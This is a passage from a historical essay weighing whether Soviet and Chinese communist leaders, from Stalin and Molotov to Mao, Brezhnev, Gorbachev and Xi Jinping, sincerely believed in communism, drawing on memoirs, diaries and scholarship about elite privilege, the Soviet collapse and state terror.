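By the early 1930s food and clothing were so scarce that access to them mattered more than salary. Senior officials used closed shops, which were cheaper than ordinary shops and barred ordinary people. Engineers and managers had about 700 of these shops in 1932. A village official tried to buy boots in a closed shop for 40 roubles. The staff refused because the boots were for more important party members, and he complained that some of them already had two pairs.

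Food parcels also varied with rank. Elena Bonner, later a well-known human rights campaigner, grew up in Moscow, where her mother and stepfather both held senior party jobs. Her stepfather's parcels came to the house and included caviar and chocolate at holidays. Her mother had to collect and pay for hers, which were much plainer. The government also built a block of 506 furnished flats for high officials across the river from the Kremlin. The flats had telephones and constant hot water.

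The leaders' practical defence was that there wasn't enough for everybody and the people running the country had to eat. If they believed this, they should have given up their privileges as supplies improved. But according to Medvedev, when the government ended rationing in 1935, high officials kept their special supplies and gained new allowances, and their salaries rose much faster than workers' wages.

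During the Second World War and the first years after it, while workers' real wages were falling, almost every high official also began to receive a monthly envelope of cash. Medvedev writes that this money was untaxed and often much more than the official's salary, and that the institutions kept it secret from their junior staff. These payments are among the strongest evidence that the leaders did not believe in equality. A leader who did believe in it might have hidden them to avoid resentment in a hungry country, but he must have known how workers would see them.

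### Privilege without property

Most officials nevertheless don't seem to have thought of themselves as a ruling class. Sheila Fitzpatrick explains this with the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's term "misrecognition", which means finding a way to think about something embarrassing so that it no longer seems embarrassing. *The Care and Feeding of Homo sovieticus* (Ohr, 2000), a review of Fitzpatrick's book on Soviet city life in the 1930s, gives the example of Stalin using the word "intelligentsia" for the whole Soviet elite. Officials could then regard their privileges as recognition for being the most cultured people in a backward country. Pasha Angelina, a tractor driver whom the party made famous and rewarded, said that she had risen "together with the people", not above them.

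Officials owned little of what they enjoyed, which made their privileges easier to reconcile with a belief in equality. The state lent them their flats, cars and country houses, and even the furniture in Bonner's home had small numbered tags on it. Half a century later, the wife of an official in the party's youth league remembered the parcels, the chauffeur and the big rooms, but said that "we had nothing of our own". This mattered to a Marxist because Marx had defined classes by who owned the factories and land, and a factory director owned no more of the factory than a chauffeur did.

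Lenin's theory of stages gave officials another reason to accept their privileges. If abundance was coming for everyone, they could think of themselves as the first to receive it. This belief was convenient and gave them little reason to ask when everyone else would receive it too. It fits self-deception better than cynicism, since a cynic would not have needed the excuse among friends. But many accounts of this thinking come from memoirs written decades later, when the writers had a reason to present themselves as innocent.

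### Cars for loyal officials

Unlike an owner, an official who borrowed his house from the state could lose it overnight if he quarrelled with his superiors. Such privileges therefore made officials dependent on whoever granted them.

In *Commissars and cars*, Lazarev and Gregory (2003) tested whether Soviet leaders used goods to buy loyalty. Most cars and trucks went to ministries and regions under quarterly plans, but anyone could write to the government and ask for one. Molotov and his two deputies decided these requests. Lazarev and Gregory collected 557 cases from 1933, covering 92 per cent of the surviving civilian requests. They reasoned that leaders who wanted to raise production would favour whoever promised the most output per vehicle, while leaders who wanted to buy loyalty would favour the people whose loyalty mattered most.

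| Who asked | Share of vehicles requested | Share of vehicles granted |
|---|---|---|
| Local government | 35.6% | 20.5% |
| Timber and small-scale industry | 10.4% | 2.7% |
| Heavy industry | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| Party bodies | 3.0% | 12.5% |
| Arts and media | 6.6% | 8.8% |
| Research institutions | 1.3% | 6.4% |

The data strongly supported the loyalty explanation, and the economists rejected the other. Petitioners often sent detailed calculations of what they would produce, but Molotov's assistant usually didn't pass these on. There is also no sign that anyone asked petitioners how many vehicles they already had, so the commission could not have been allocating them by need. The economists compare the cars to gifts, because the state sold them for far less than people would have paid and expected loyalty in return.

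Part of the pattern may exist simply because a request for one car is easier to grant than a request for twenty. Heavy industry also got plenty of vehicles through the regular plans. And even if Molotov was buying loyalty, he could have thought that communism depended on loyal officials. The study is better evidence of how the leaders kept control than of what they believed.

### Stalin's villas and Molotov's savings

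Stalin dressed simply for most of his life and often slept on a sofa. His daughter, Svetlana Alliluyeva, wrote that his salary piled up in his desk in unopened packets because he had nothing to spend it on. But he had about two dozen residences, from the Moscow region to the Black Sea. Gateway to Russia's *How Joseph Stalin would spend his summer vacations* explains these as a security measure, since often neither he nor his guards knew in advance where he would sleep. That could explain the number of houses, but not why so many were in the country's best holiday regions.

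He also had the state rebuild Sochi, the Black Sea resort where he had one of his villas. The Moscow Times (2018) puts the cost at more than a billion roubles in the 1930s. Much of it went on the sulphur springs, which Soviet leaders used for their health. Sochi was also a resort for ordinary workers, so only part of the money was spent on the leaders' comfort.

Stalin's way of life doesn't show whether he believed in equality. A man who cared only about power could have lived the same way, and so could a devoted Marxist who thought his safety mattered to the revolution. The sofa and the unopened pay packets suggest that he didn't care about money, but he had no use for it when the state supplied everything. The villas don't show that he was greedy either.

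Molotov's case is more useful, because he lived for almost thirty years after losing power. He had once decided who got a car, but when he died in November 1986, aged 96, his only savings were 500 roubles for his funeral. *Material Support of the Soviet Regional Party-Political Elite during the 1960s-1980s* (Pakhomov, 2021) puts average pay at the time at about 200 roubles a month and a regional party chief's salary at 600.

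The story comes from *Molotov Remembers* (1993) by Felix Chuev, a writer who visited Molotov regularly for seventeen years and admired him. Chuev says Molotov was thrifty, turning off unneeded lights and wearing the same coat for decades. He adds that Molotov spent his last twenty years in a state-owned country house, with two women to look after him. Molotov had little need of savings, but he clearly hadn't used his years in power to put money aside.

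Molotov's other actions are better evidence of conviction. The party expelled him in 1962, and he petitioned for years to be readmitted. He kept defending collectivisation and the Great Terror, although accepting the party's newer view of Stalin might have helped his case. He also refused to write harmless memoirs that the censors would have passed. The party readmitted him only in 1984. He seems to have believed in the system he had helped to build, though none of this shows that he cared about equality.

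### Mao's patches and royalties

The museum in Mao's home village, Shaoshan, displays a nightshirt of his with 73 patches. His official salary in his later years was 404.80 yuan a month, several times a worker's wage but modest for the ruler of a large country. The party, which chose the museum's exhibits, presents both as proof that he lived simply.

Mao also earned royalties on his books, which hundreds of millions of people had to study. The party kept the money in an account for him, and he gave some of it to relatives, staff and old acquaintances. Estimates of the total start at a little over a million yuan, or more than two hundred years of his salary. Jung Chang and Jon Halliday's biography *Mao: The Unknown Story* calls him the only millionaire that Mao's China created. It also claims that the best craftsmen in Shanghai mended his old clothes because he found worn cloth more comfortable,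 and that this cost far more than buying new ones.

Many historians of China distrust Chang and Halliday's book, which portrays Mao as having hardly any beliefs. But the pair did visit "over two dozen" of his private villas, according to the London Review of Books, and some are now open to tourists. One is near Shaoshan. Mao had asked for a few thatched huts to retire to, but local officials gave him a villa, built between 1960 and 1962 while people in the province were starving. The villa is stronger evidence against his sincerity than his patched nightshirt is for it, because building the villa used up labour and materials during a famine, while wearing patched clothes required no sacrifice from him.

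### The doctor's testimony

The most detailed account of Mao's private life is *The Private Life of Chairman Mao*, a memoir published in the United States in 1994 by Li Zhisui, who said he had been Mao's doctor for 22 years. Li describes an old man who cared little for elegance but denied himself almost nothing he wanted. According to Li, Mao held meetings lying naked in bed, never brushed his teeth, took large amounts of sleeping pills and slept with many young women brought to dances at the leaders' compound.

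The political scientist Andrew Nathan wrote in the book's introduction that no authorised account of Mao "rings as true". The journalist Jonathan Mirsky agrees in his ChinaFile review, *Unmasking the Monster*.

Others had doubts, partly because of how Li produced the book. Jenne (2026), in *Mao's Doctor Knew Too Much*, explains that Li had burned his diaries during the Cultural Revolution and rewrote them from memory in Illinois. His editor, Anne Thurston, spent two years turning a disordered manuscript into a story. The translator later suggested that the publisher had pushed for more scandal. Li died four months after publication, so he could not answer most of his critics.

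Mao's secretary, his nurse and another member of his medical staff signed a statement that Li had lied or misremembered. They said he became Mao's doctor only in 1957, not in 1954 as he claimed, which would mean he wasn't there for some of the events he described. But they were writing in China, where the government had banned the book, so they could hardly have agreed with it in public.

Frederick Teiwes, a specialist on Chinese elite politics, judged Li's memoir more carefully in an interview with Bakken (1997), *Livläkare Li Zhisuis memoarer*. He thought that Li had exaggerated his closeness to Mao, relied on gossip about politics and set out to make Mao look bad. For example, Li calls Mao ruthless, but Mao often acts as a peacemaker in the household quarrels he describes. Teiwes still valued the book for what Li had seen himself, such as how everyone around Mao treated him like an emperor.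 When Mao flew, the authorities grounded every other aircraft in the country.

If Teiwes is right, Li is most reliable on subjects such as food, clothes and daily habits. He is also most believable when he reports something to Mao's credit, and he confirms that Mao gave up meat during the famine. The dispute over when Li started work doesn't affect this claim, because he was Mao's doctor by 1960 on either account. Chang and Halliday are more skeptical and cite a menu of European dishes, including meat, that Mao's staff drew up for him in the spring of 1961.

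Mao probably gave up meat for a time, and he would have missed it because he loved fatty pork. He may have done this because the famine troubled him, or because he wanted his staff to think it did. But giving up meat did not feed anyone, and he could have saved many lives through his orders on grain.

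## The decline of belief after Stalin, and Gorbachev

When the Soviet party readmitted Molotov in 1984, he was 94 and still defended what he had done for communism. Many of the officials who ran the party by then no longer expected communism to come. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became leader the next year, took Lenin more seriously than most of them did, and by the end of 1991 the Soviet Union had broken up. These events alone don't show that the officials' cynicism had kept the system stable or that Gorbachev's belief destroyed it.

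### Khrushchev's deadlines

Khrushchev joined the Bolsheviks in 1918 and rose under Stalin, helping to carry out the Great Terror in Moscow and Ukraine. The best sign that he expected communism to come is that he gave dates for it. Stalin never published his draft programmes, but Khrushchev published his in 1961 and said that the present generation of Soviet people would live under communism. However, he was already 67, so he would probably not be the leader held responsible if the 1980 deadline was missed.

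Khrushchev's shorter deadlines are better evidence of what he believed. In May 1957 he promised that the country would soon produce as much meat, milk and butter per head as the United States, although his economists had told him that reaching the American level for meat would take until 1975. Alexei Larionov, the party secretary in Ryazan, then pledged to triple his region's meat deliveries in a single year. He met the target in 1959 by slaughtering dairy cows and breeding stock and buying animals from other regions. Khrushchev held him up as a model, but the region's farming collapsed, and Larionov killed himself in 1960. Khrushchev is unlikely to have publicized Larionov's success if he knew how it had been achieved. Like Mao in 1958, he seems to have believed false figures because they confirmed his hopes.

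Khrushchev had mixed motives for denouncing Stalin in 1956. The speech hurt rivals such as Molotov and Kaganovich, who had been closer to Stalin in the worst years. But Khrushchev had approved arrests himself, and the speech helped set off a revolt in Hungary that autumn. William Taubman, a biographer of both Khrushchev and Gorbachev, thinks Khrushchev acted partly out of guilt and hoped to save Lenin's cause by separating it from Stalin. His faith in that cause did not rule out violence. In 1962 he backed using troops against strikers in Novocherkassk, and the soldiers shot more than twenty people dead.

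### Brezhnev and the "tall tale"

Brezhnev and his allies removed Khrushchev in 1964 and stopped mentioning his promise of communism by 1980. They soon began saying that the country had reached "developed socialism", a stage with no end date.

Brezhnev joined the party in 1931, when membership helped a career. According to a review of Susanne Schattenberg's biography in The New York Review of Books, he would probably have stayed a minor administrator if the Great Terror had not emptied the posts above him. His early life included nothing like the years of prison and exile that suggest the Old Bolsheviks believed in their cause.

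The most quoted evidence that Brezhnev was a cynic comes from a memoir his niece, Luba Brezhneva, published in the United States in 1995. She wrote that he once told his brother Yakov, her father, that communism was "a tall tale for popular consumption". He supposedly said that the people had lost their tsar and their church and needed something to believe in.

This is weak evidence. The remark reached readers thirteen years after Brezhnev's death, through his brother and then his niece. She also had a grievance, because the KGB had pursued her after she began an affair with an East German colonel, as Kirkus Reviews' *The World I Left Behind* recounts. Publishers Weekly's *The World I Left Behind* describes the book as an exposé of the elite's drinking and womanising, and criticises her for romanticising herself. Even if Brezhnev said it, he may have been joking with his brother. He could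 also have doubted that money and the state would ever disappear, and still have thought Soviet socialism better than capitalism.

Anatoly Chernyaev's diary is a better source because he wrote it at the time. He worked in the Central Committee's International Department, which dealt with foreign communist parties, and in 1986 he became Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser. The New Year's Day entry in *The Diary of Anatoly S. Chernyaev, 1977* records a talk with a colleague about "our despair". For almost a month, television had been showing the awards Brezhnev received for his seventieth birthday, and Chernyaev doubted that anyone, including party officials, could watch without mockery.

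But officials could mock Brezhnev's medals without mocking the doctrine. In its introduction to the same diary, the National Security Archive notes how much Chernyaev loved Lenin. One of Lenin's essays made him jump up and run around the room, chuckling with delight.

Vladimir Bukovsky, a dissident whom the Soviet authorities had locked up for about twelve years, copied large numbers of secret party papers in 1992. He had good reason to call the leaders cynics, but in the Bukovsky Archive's *What "They" Believed* he admits he still could not say with confidence whether they understood what they were doing. He thought they could no longer tell information from propaganda, which describes self-deception better than cynicism.

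### Repeating the words

The anthropologist Alexei Yurchak, who grew up in Leningrad, thinks that "did they believe it?" is often the wrong question to ask about the late Soviet period. His book *Everything Was Forever, Until It Was No More* (2005) starts with how official language changed after Stalin's death. Stalin could decide which phrases were correct. Nobody had that authority after him, so party writers protected themselves by copying phrases others had used, and speeches and newspaper editorials became almost interchangeable.

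Yurchak borrows a distinction from the philosopher J. L. Austin. A sentence can describe the world, and saying it can also do something, as "I do" does at a wedding. Yurchak argues that under Brezhnev the descriptive meaning of official language mattered less and less, while what people did by using it mattered as much as ever. When the chairman of a youth league meeting asked who was in favour of a resolution, everyone raised a hand, though many had not listened to it. They were showing that they were normal members of the group rather than giving an opinion on the resolution. This left them free to pursue things they cared about, from scientific work to Western rock music.

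Unlike believers and cynics, the speakers Yurchak describes didn't consider whether official statements were true, so they had no hidden opinion about it. Many of them also sincerely valued things they associated with socialism, such as equality, education and concern for others. One of his examples is a youth league secretary who despised the league's pointless paperwork but believed in its useful work and in communist ideals.

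*The Diary of Anatoly Chernyaev 1981* describes similar behaviour much higher up. Before a party congress, Chernyaev's department was writing passages of praise for Soviet policy that foreign communist parties were supposed to insert into their own speeches. His chief, Boris Ponomarev, learned that other leaders had written to Brezhnev praising his draft report. Ponomarev smiled as he showed Chernyaev the praise he was writing himself. The smile suggests that he knew his praise was insincere, which is closer to cynicism than Yurchak's account allows.

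Yurchak mostly studied educated young people in cities and relied partly on what they remembered in the 1990s, so his theory may fit the Politburo less well. But it does explain how the official language could collapse so fast. Once Gorbachev invited people to ask whether its familiar sentences were true, people could no longer repeat them as a harmless ritual.

### What the elite thought in 1991

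In June 1991 the American political scientist Judith Kullberg interviewed members of the Moscow elite at length about their political views. The economist David Kotz and the journalist Fred Weir reported in *Revolution from Above* (1997) that 76.7 per cent of her interviewees favoured capitalism, 12.3 per cent democratic socialism, and 9.6 per cent communism or nationalism. Those percentages match 56, 9 and 7 people out of 73, so the sample was probably small.

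Ordinary people were much less keen on capitalism. In a poll in European Russia the month before, 10 per cent wanted socialism as it had been, 36 per cent a more democratic socialism, 23 per cent capitalism on the Swedish model, and 17 per cent the free market of the United States or Germany.

Kullberg's interviews are good evidence that few influential people in Moscow believed in communism by the summer of 1991. They cannot show what those people believed in 1985, before six years of open debate and new chances to make money. Kullberg and Zimmerman's *Liberal Elites, Socialist Masses, and Problems of Russian Democracy* found, in surveys from 1992 to 1995, that Russians' ideology depended considerably on their economic opportunities. Some members of the elite may have stopped believing in socialism because they could now make money under capitalism.

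Paul Hollander, a Hungarian-born sociologist, thought the loss of belief went back further. For *Political Will and Personal Belief* (1999), he studied the memoirs and statements of communist leaders, officials and defectors. He found that many had slowly stopped believing as they compared what the system promised with what it delivered. They then lost the will to defend it by force, because they no longer thought they had the right to. His explanation fits the feeble resistance of most communist parties in Eastern Europe in 1989. But most of his witnesses wrote after they had broken with communism or after it had fallen, when they had reason to claim early doubts. He also wrote less about officials who had never believed much.

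### Gorbachev's Lenin

Gorbachev was born in 1931 to a peasant family in southern Russia. Stalin's police arrested both his grandfathers, but he grew up a communist and studied law in Moscow. His university friend Zdeněk Mlynář, later a leader of the Czechoslovak reforms of 1968, said that the young Gorbachev was a Stalinist like everyone else. According to *Political views of Mikhail Gorbachev*, Mlynář also said that Gorbachev, unlike most students, did not treat Marxism as axioms to memorise. By 1979 Mlynář was describing him as "open-minded, intelligent, and anti-Stalinist".

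As leader, Gorbachev kept Lenin's works on his desk, and aides recalled him reading passages aloud to them. He most admired the Lenin of 1921 to 1923, who brought back markets and wrote that the party's whole view of socialism had changed. He learned from this example that a communist could admit a mistake and start again. He paid less attention to Lenin's ban on factions in the same years, and Soviet editors had kept Lenin's harshest documents out of print.

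Quoting Lenin was also useful because conservatives in the party found it hard to object. Chernyaev saw that Gorbachev liked to express new ideas in old words. His example, in *The Diary of Anatoly S. Chernyaev, 1990*, is "workers' private property", a phrase for the draft party platform. Gorbachev's public references to Lenin are therefore weak evidence of what he believed by the end of the 1980s. His reading to aides in private is better evidence of what he believed at the start.

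These are the main steps in his change of view:

| Date | What Gorbachev did |
|---|---|
| October 1987 | Brings the Politburo a draft report that endorses "socialist pluralism" |
| February 1988 | Tells the Central Committee that the party is not departing one step from Marxism-Leninism |
| June to July 1988 | Persuades a party conference to vote for contested elections |
| December 1988 | Tells the United Nations that every country must be free to choose its system |
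| January 1990 | Agrees with Chernyaev to keep the term "Marxism-Leninism" out of the new party platform |
| February to March 1990 | Gets the party's guaranteed "leading role" removed from the constitution |

In *Did Gorbachev as General Secretary Become a Social Democrat?* (2013), the Oxford political scientist Archie Brown argues that he did. Brown thinks that Gorbachev wanted fundamental change from 1988, and that the party's main programme documents of 1990 and 1991 were essentially social democratic.

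In October 1990 Gorbachev told the Spanish prime minister, Felipe González, that he "was and remain[ed] a socialist". According to Brown (2021), in *Mikhail Gorbachev*, Gorbachev defined socialism as moving towards freedom, developing democracy and creating a better life for the people. That definition includes neither a classless society nor the end of private ownership, and many liberals could accept it. Gorbachev had also begun to speak of the "socialist choice" instead of communism. Lenin had thought communism inevitable, but the new phrase implies, as *How Communist Is Gorbachev's Communism?* points out, that a people who chose socialism in 1917 may one day choose something else.

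Chernyaev's diary makes Gorbachev seem less certain than this list of steps suggests. In an entry from May 1989, Chernyaev wrote that Gorbachev had no concept of where the country was going (*Diary of Anatoly Chernyaev regarding Gorbachev's State of Mind*, 2010). When Gorbachev talked of socialist values and the ideals of October, Chernyaev heard only "emptiness" behind the words. In January 1990 Chernyaev wrote that Gorbachev "does not believe in any ideology", but three weeks later he complained that fears from the past still kept Gorbachev from breaking with Leninism.

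Chernyaev probably meant that Gorbachev would not fight the West over doctrine, since he was contrasting him with Khrushchev, who had still wanted to bury capitalism. Chernyaev also wanted Gorbachev to move faster. On the eve of Gorbachev's visit to East Germany in October 1989, Chernyaev welcomed the dismantling of socialism as a force in the world (*Diary of Anatoly Chernyaev regarding Mikhail Gorbachev's Visit to the GDR*), while Gorbachev was anxious about it. Gorbachev seems to have given up the doctrine one part at a time, without a single moment of decision.

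### Tbilisi, Baku and Vilnius

Gorbachev's predecessors had sent tanks into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. In January 1989 a Politburo ally, Vadim Medvedev, warned him that his talk of free choice would cause a crisis in Eastern Europe. Gorbachev replied that the people there would have to decide for themselves how to live. When they overthrew their communist governments that year, he left the Soviet troops in their barracks.

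Gorbachev's record inside the Soviet Union is worse. On 9 April 1989 soldiers attacked a crowd in Tbilisi, the capital of Georgia, with gas and sharpened spades, and about twenty people died, most of them women. Georgia's party leaders had asked for troops while Gorbachev was returning from London. He said he had wanted a political solution, and the evidence that he approved the attack is weak.

Gorbachev is more clearly responsible for what happened in Baku, the capital of Azerbaijan, in January 1990. After mobs murdered Armenians there, he declared a state of emergency and the army shot its way into the city, killing more than a hundred people. Chernyaev wrote that Gorbachev had no political solution, only a duty to protect people from massacre. But most of the killing of Armenians had ended before the army arrived, and a nationalist movement was close to taking power, so he was probably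 also defending Soviet rule.

Soviet tanks and special forces seized the television tower in Vilnius, Lithuania, on 13 January 1991. Lithuania had declared independence the previous March, and three days before the attack Gorbachev had demanded that it restore the Soviet constitution. Lithuanian prosecutors counted fourteen dead and about 700 injured, according to Cyprus Mail's *While rest of EU mourns, Baltics recall Gorbachev as agent of repression* (2022). No one has found a written order from Gorbachev, but he did not condemn the attack or dismiss the men responsible.

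Chernyaev wrote a letter of resignation, and his secretary locked it in her safe. In his diary entry for 17 January, Chernyaev (1991) says he asked Gorbachev why he needed tanks and told him they were the ruin of his cause. Gorbachev answered that he could not openly disown the army after Lithuanians had humiliated soldiers and their families. Chernyaev concluded that Gorbachev was now following "the logic of protecting power at all costs".

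Even so, Chernyaev stayed. Rodric Braithwaite, then British ambassador in Moscow, recalled Chernyaev telling him a few days later that he was staying because he knew Gorbachev's policies had not really changed (Savranskaya and Melyakova, 2011, *The Diary of Anatoly Chernyaev, 1991*). Later events mostly support him. Troops did not go on to storm the Lithuanian parliament, and when the leaders of the other republics dissolved the Soviet Union in December, Gorbachev resigned without asking the army to save it.

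Gorbachev was therefore willing to risk some bloodshed to hold the Soviet Union together, and willing to protect officers who had caused it. But he would not accept killing on the scale needed to save the Union.

### Whether a believer brought the system down

The argument that a sincere believer destroyed the system is partly convincing. Gorbachev repeatedly gave up power for the sake of reform, which a cynic would have had no reason to do. The New York Review of Books asks why a false reformer would undermine the authority of a party that he could have controlled by leaving it alone. He may have expected to keep his power in another form, since he had the new legislature elect him president in March 1990. But if he had cared mainly about his position, changing nothing would have been safer.

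Brown (2010), in *Gorbachev and Perestroika*, also makes a good case that nothing forced change in 1985. The economy was stagnating, with official growth of 2.7 per cent in 1984 and a true rate nearer zero, but it was not in crisis, and the dissident movement was weaker than ten years earlier. Brown thinks Gorbachev was the only reformer among the Politburo's voting members, and that his colleagues chose him without knowing how much he wanted to change. The Nation's *The End of the Story?*, a review of Brown's history of communism, likewise credits Gorbachev alone with the mostly peaceful end of Soviet communism.

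Stephen Kotkin agrees that the system could have lasted for years. In *Armageddon Averted* (2001), he argues that Gorbachev and others of his generation believed in a humane socialism that Stalin had spoiled, and destroyed the system by trying to recover that socialism. In 1988, for example, Gorbachev broke up the party's central staff to weaken opponents of reform, without seeing that the staff also held the republics together. In Kotkin's account, Gorbachev was mistaken about how to achieve humane socialism. A leader who had never taken that promise seriously would have been less likely to act on the mistake.

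Vladislav Zubok judges Gorbachev more harshly than William Taubman does. In *Collapse* (2021), Zubok emphasises Gorbachev's Leninist faith in grand transformation, his badly planned economic reforms and his reluctance to use force or take unpopular decisions. He thinks a more cautious and authoritarian reformer might have saved the state. In *Gorbachev* (2017), Taubman admires the same reluctance, traces it to Gorbachev's character as much as to his ideas, and regards him as a tragic hero.

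The contrast between Gorbachev as a believer and Brezhnev's colleagues as cynics is too simple. Bukovsky's bewilderment and Yurchak's theory suggest that Brezhnev's colleagues were not all cynics, and Gorbachev no longer believed in communism when the Soviet system collapsed. His faith in Lenin helps to explain why he began the reforms and expected them to work. But by 1990 he was giving away the party's powers because he had come to value elections and free debate for their own sake. Other believers had held on to power, including Stalin, whose Marxism never led him to give up any of it.

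### Decline and profit

Some historians think economic decline mattered more than anything Gorbachev believed. Growth had almost stopped, and a fall in the oil price in 1986 cost the government much of its foreign income. These problems explain why the leaders wanted to improve the economy, but not why Gorbachev put contested elections and free speech ahead of economic reform, as Brown points out. China's leaders had begun to free their markets in 1978 without giving up the party's control. The Soviet government's money problems became desperate only in the country's last years, partly because of Gorbachev's reforms.

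Other explanations start with the officials. The political scientist Steven Solnick argued in *Stealing the State* (1998) that Soviet institutions collapsed much as a bank does in a run. Factory directors and youth league secretaries controlled state property, and they obeyed because their superiors could dismiss them. From 1987 new laws let them set up businesses and keep profits, and weakened their superiors' control. Some officials moved state money and equipment into firms they ran themselves. When others saw them get away with it, they hurried to do the same before nothing was left.

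Kotz and Weir think that much of the elite went further and decided to abandon socialism. A Soviet factory director lived well, but he could not own the factory or leave it to his children. Under capitalism he could do both. They argue that this is why so many officials backed Boris Yeltsin, the Russian leader who broke with Gorbachev and brought in capitalism.

The Marxist economist Hillel Ticktin doubts that Gorbachev was as isolated as Brown describes. In a review of Brown reposted by the blogger a-kleber, he points out that nobody could reach the top without institutional backing and a good deal of ruthlessness, and that Gorbachev soon dismissed many of the old officials.

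The officials' interests explain the end of the Soviet Union much better than the beginning of reform. In 1985 they had no legal way to turn state property into their own, and no sign that they would soon get one. Gorbachev gave them the opportunity. When hardliners tried to remove him in August 1991, few officials were willing to fight for the old system, either because they had stopped believing in it, as Hollander thought, or because they already had something better.

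### Xi Jinping's Marxism

In a December 2012 speech to officials that soon leaked, China's current leader, Xi Jinping, said that the Soviet party fell because its ideals and convictions had wavered, and that in the end nobody had been man enough to resist. Since then he has made party members study Marxism and has punished people who criticise the party's history.

Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who wrote his doctoral thesis on Xi, thinks Xi means what he says. In *The World According to Xi Jinping*, Rudd (2022) argued that under Xi "ideology drives policy more often than the other way around". He says Xi has moved politics to the left by extending the party's control over life, and economics to the left by favouring state companies and restricting private ones. He says Xi has also moved foreign policy to the nationalist right, strengthened by a Marxist belief that history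 is on China's side. In his book *On Xi Jinping*, Rudd calls this combination "Marxist nationalism". The Diplomat's *Kevin Rudd on Xi Jinping* (2024) quotes his view that Xi has made China "more Leninist, more Marxist and more nationalist".

Hall's (2025) review of *On Xi Jinping* found the book thoroughly researched but noted that some critics doubt how much of this ideology is Xi's own work. Inside Story raises the question of whether China is Marxist at all and whether ideology causes its policies. In *The Political Thought of Xi Jinping* (2024), Steve Tsang and Olivia Cheung see party control and nationalism as central to Xi's thought and Marx as much less important.

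Policies that strengthen the party can't show whether a leader sincerely believes in future equality, because a cynical leader would want them too. Xi's restrictions on technology companies and private tutoring from 2020 are somewhat better evidence of belief, since they reduced China's growth and employment. But they also broke up centres of wealth that the party did not control, and by 2025 Xi was publicly encouraging private business again.

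Evidence that Xi Jinping believes in equality is weaker. In 2021 he campaigned for "common prosperity", but he also warned against "welfarism" that would support lazy people, and China still taxes the rich lightly. Like Stalin, he could be a sincere Marxist without much interest in making people equal. He grew up among people who, like his father, Xi Zhongxun, saw suffering for the party as proof of devotion, so his loyalty to the party is easier to believe than any faith in a classless society. Historians have no private letters from Xi like those Stalin sent to Molotov.

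## Whether conviction caused mass violence

Stalin and Gorbachev both admired Lenin, but Stalin's police shot about 700,000 people in 1937 and 1938, while Gorbachev would not accept killing on the scale needed to save the Soviet Union. Some historians blame the ideal itself for killings like Stalin's, arguing that people certain of a perfect future will do anything to reach it.

### From a perfect society to a duty to kill

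The argument that leads from the ideal to the killing has four steps:

1. A perfect society is certain to come, and it is near.
2. Some groups of people stand in its way.
3. Anyone who can remove those groups has a duty to do so.
4. The perfect society will last for ever, so no finite number of deaths can outweigh it.

A communist could believe in the classless society and still reject any of these steps. Lenin wrote in 1917 that nobody could know how soon full communism would come. Someone who expected it in two hundred years could let the old classes die out. In the 1920s Bukharin argued that even the kulaks, the better-off peasants, would gradually grow into socialism through cooperatives and state banks, so the party did not have to get rid of them.

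"Removing" a group can also mean taking its property rather than killing its members. For Marx, class depended on ownership, so a capitalist who loses his factory is no longer a capitalist, and there is no further reason in his theory to kill him.

The claim about endless good also has a flaw. Suppose communism will arrive in 1960 if the party kills nobody, and in 1959 if it shoots 400,000 people. Both futures contain endless years of communism, so the killing gains only one year, which the believer has to weigh against 400,000 lives. If he replies that communism will never come without the killing, he no longer thinks its arrival is certain.

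People often act on arguments with holes in them, though, and the Bolsheviks may have acted on this one.

### Slezkine's apocalyptic sect

The historian Yuri Slezkine makes the fullest case that communist leaders sincerely believed their promises. His book *The House of Government* (2017) follows the officials who lived in a big block of flats across the river from the Kremlin. He calls the Bolsheviks millenarians, meaning people who expect the existing order to end soon and violently, and an eternity of harmony to follow (Weir, Luehrmann and Slezkine, 2018, *A conversation with Yuri Slezkine*). He says that Bolshevism was literally a form of millenarianism, as early Christianity was.

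Slezkine argues that the violence came from disappointment. The Bolsheviks took power but the new world did not arrive, so they had to explain the delay. A review by a CIA officer quotes Slezkine as saying that the more intensely a sect expects the end, the more implacable its enemies seem. Its members then feel a greater need to stick together and search more urgently for scapegoats.

Slezkine also compares the Great Terror to a panic in the United States in the 1980s, when people accused hundreds of childcare centres of ritual abuse. The comparison makes the Terror easier to imagine, but it also suggests that people can hunt for imaginary enemies without believing that a classless society is coming.

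Several reviewers think Slezkine's theory explains too little. The New York Review of Books complains that it explains the Terror with little more than the claim that the Bolsheviks were millenarians and "this is what millenarians do". Slezkine's other examples of millenarian sects include the Jehovah's Witnesses, who expect the world to end but refuse to fight in wars, so that expectation alone cannot explain why some sects kill.

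Control of a state may help explain the violence. David-Fox (2018), in *Bolshevik Millenarianism as Academic Blockbuster*, objects that Slezkine leaves the modern state out of his explanation, although Lenin and Stalin both wanted above all to capture it and make it stronger. David-Fox prefers Erik van Ree's description of the Soviet order as a "faith-evidence hybrid", in which the leaders took the final goal on faith but needed real knowledge to build factories and armies. This fits Stalin's willingness to drop schemes that failed, such as the continuous working week.

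Sheila Fitzpatrick, who reviewed *The House of Government* for the London Review of Books, says Slezkine persuaded her "up to a point". She can accept that Lenin was a millenarian until October 1917, but thinks responsibility sobered him after that. She still thinks other Bolsheviks were too practical to be millenarians, and cannot believe that Lenin's wife, Nadezhda Krupskaya, ever was one.

The theory that conviction caused mass violence is weakest at explaining when the violence happened. The party had held much the same doctrine for decades when death sentences rose from 1,118 in 1936 to 353,074 in 1937, according to the police's table. The table omits many executions in other years, but not nearly enough to explain the increase.

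### How Lenin justified terror

In *Lenin's Terror* (2012), James Ryan examines Lenin's own reasons for killing. He thinks ideology was the main reason the party's leaders were so violent, but that it cannot be separated from the violence around them. The First World War was central to Lenin's case. Capitalist governments had sent millions of men to their deaths, and Lenin thought only a revolution could end such wars. He therefore regarded civil war against the capitalists as a just war.

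Lenin was comparing one finite number of deaths with another. His argument therefore depended on his forecast that capitalism would keep producing world wars and that communism would stop them, rather than on an endless good. A believer who came to doubt the forecast would have had to reconsider whether the killing was justified.

In 1918, Lenin's government openly called its policy "Red Terror." Spencer (2020), in *Repressions Are Necessary; the Newspaper Hype Is Not*, shows that the party later reserved the word "terror" for its enemies' actions. He quotes the historian David Shearer, who found that Soviet leaders and police officials thought of the mass arrests of the 1930s as a cleansing of society. People who believed they were doing their duty might have described their work this way, but so might people trying to avoid thinking about the victims.

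### The deportation of the kulaks

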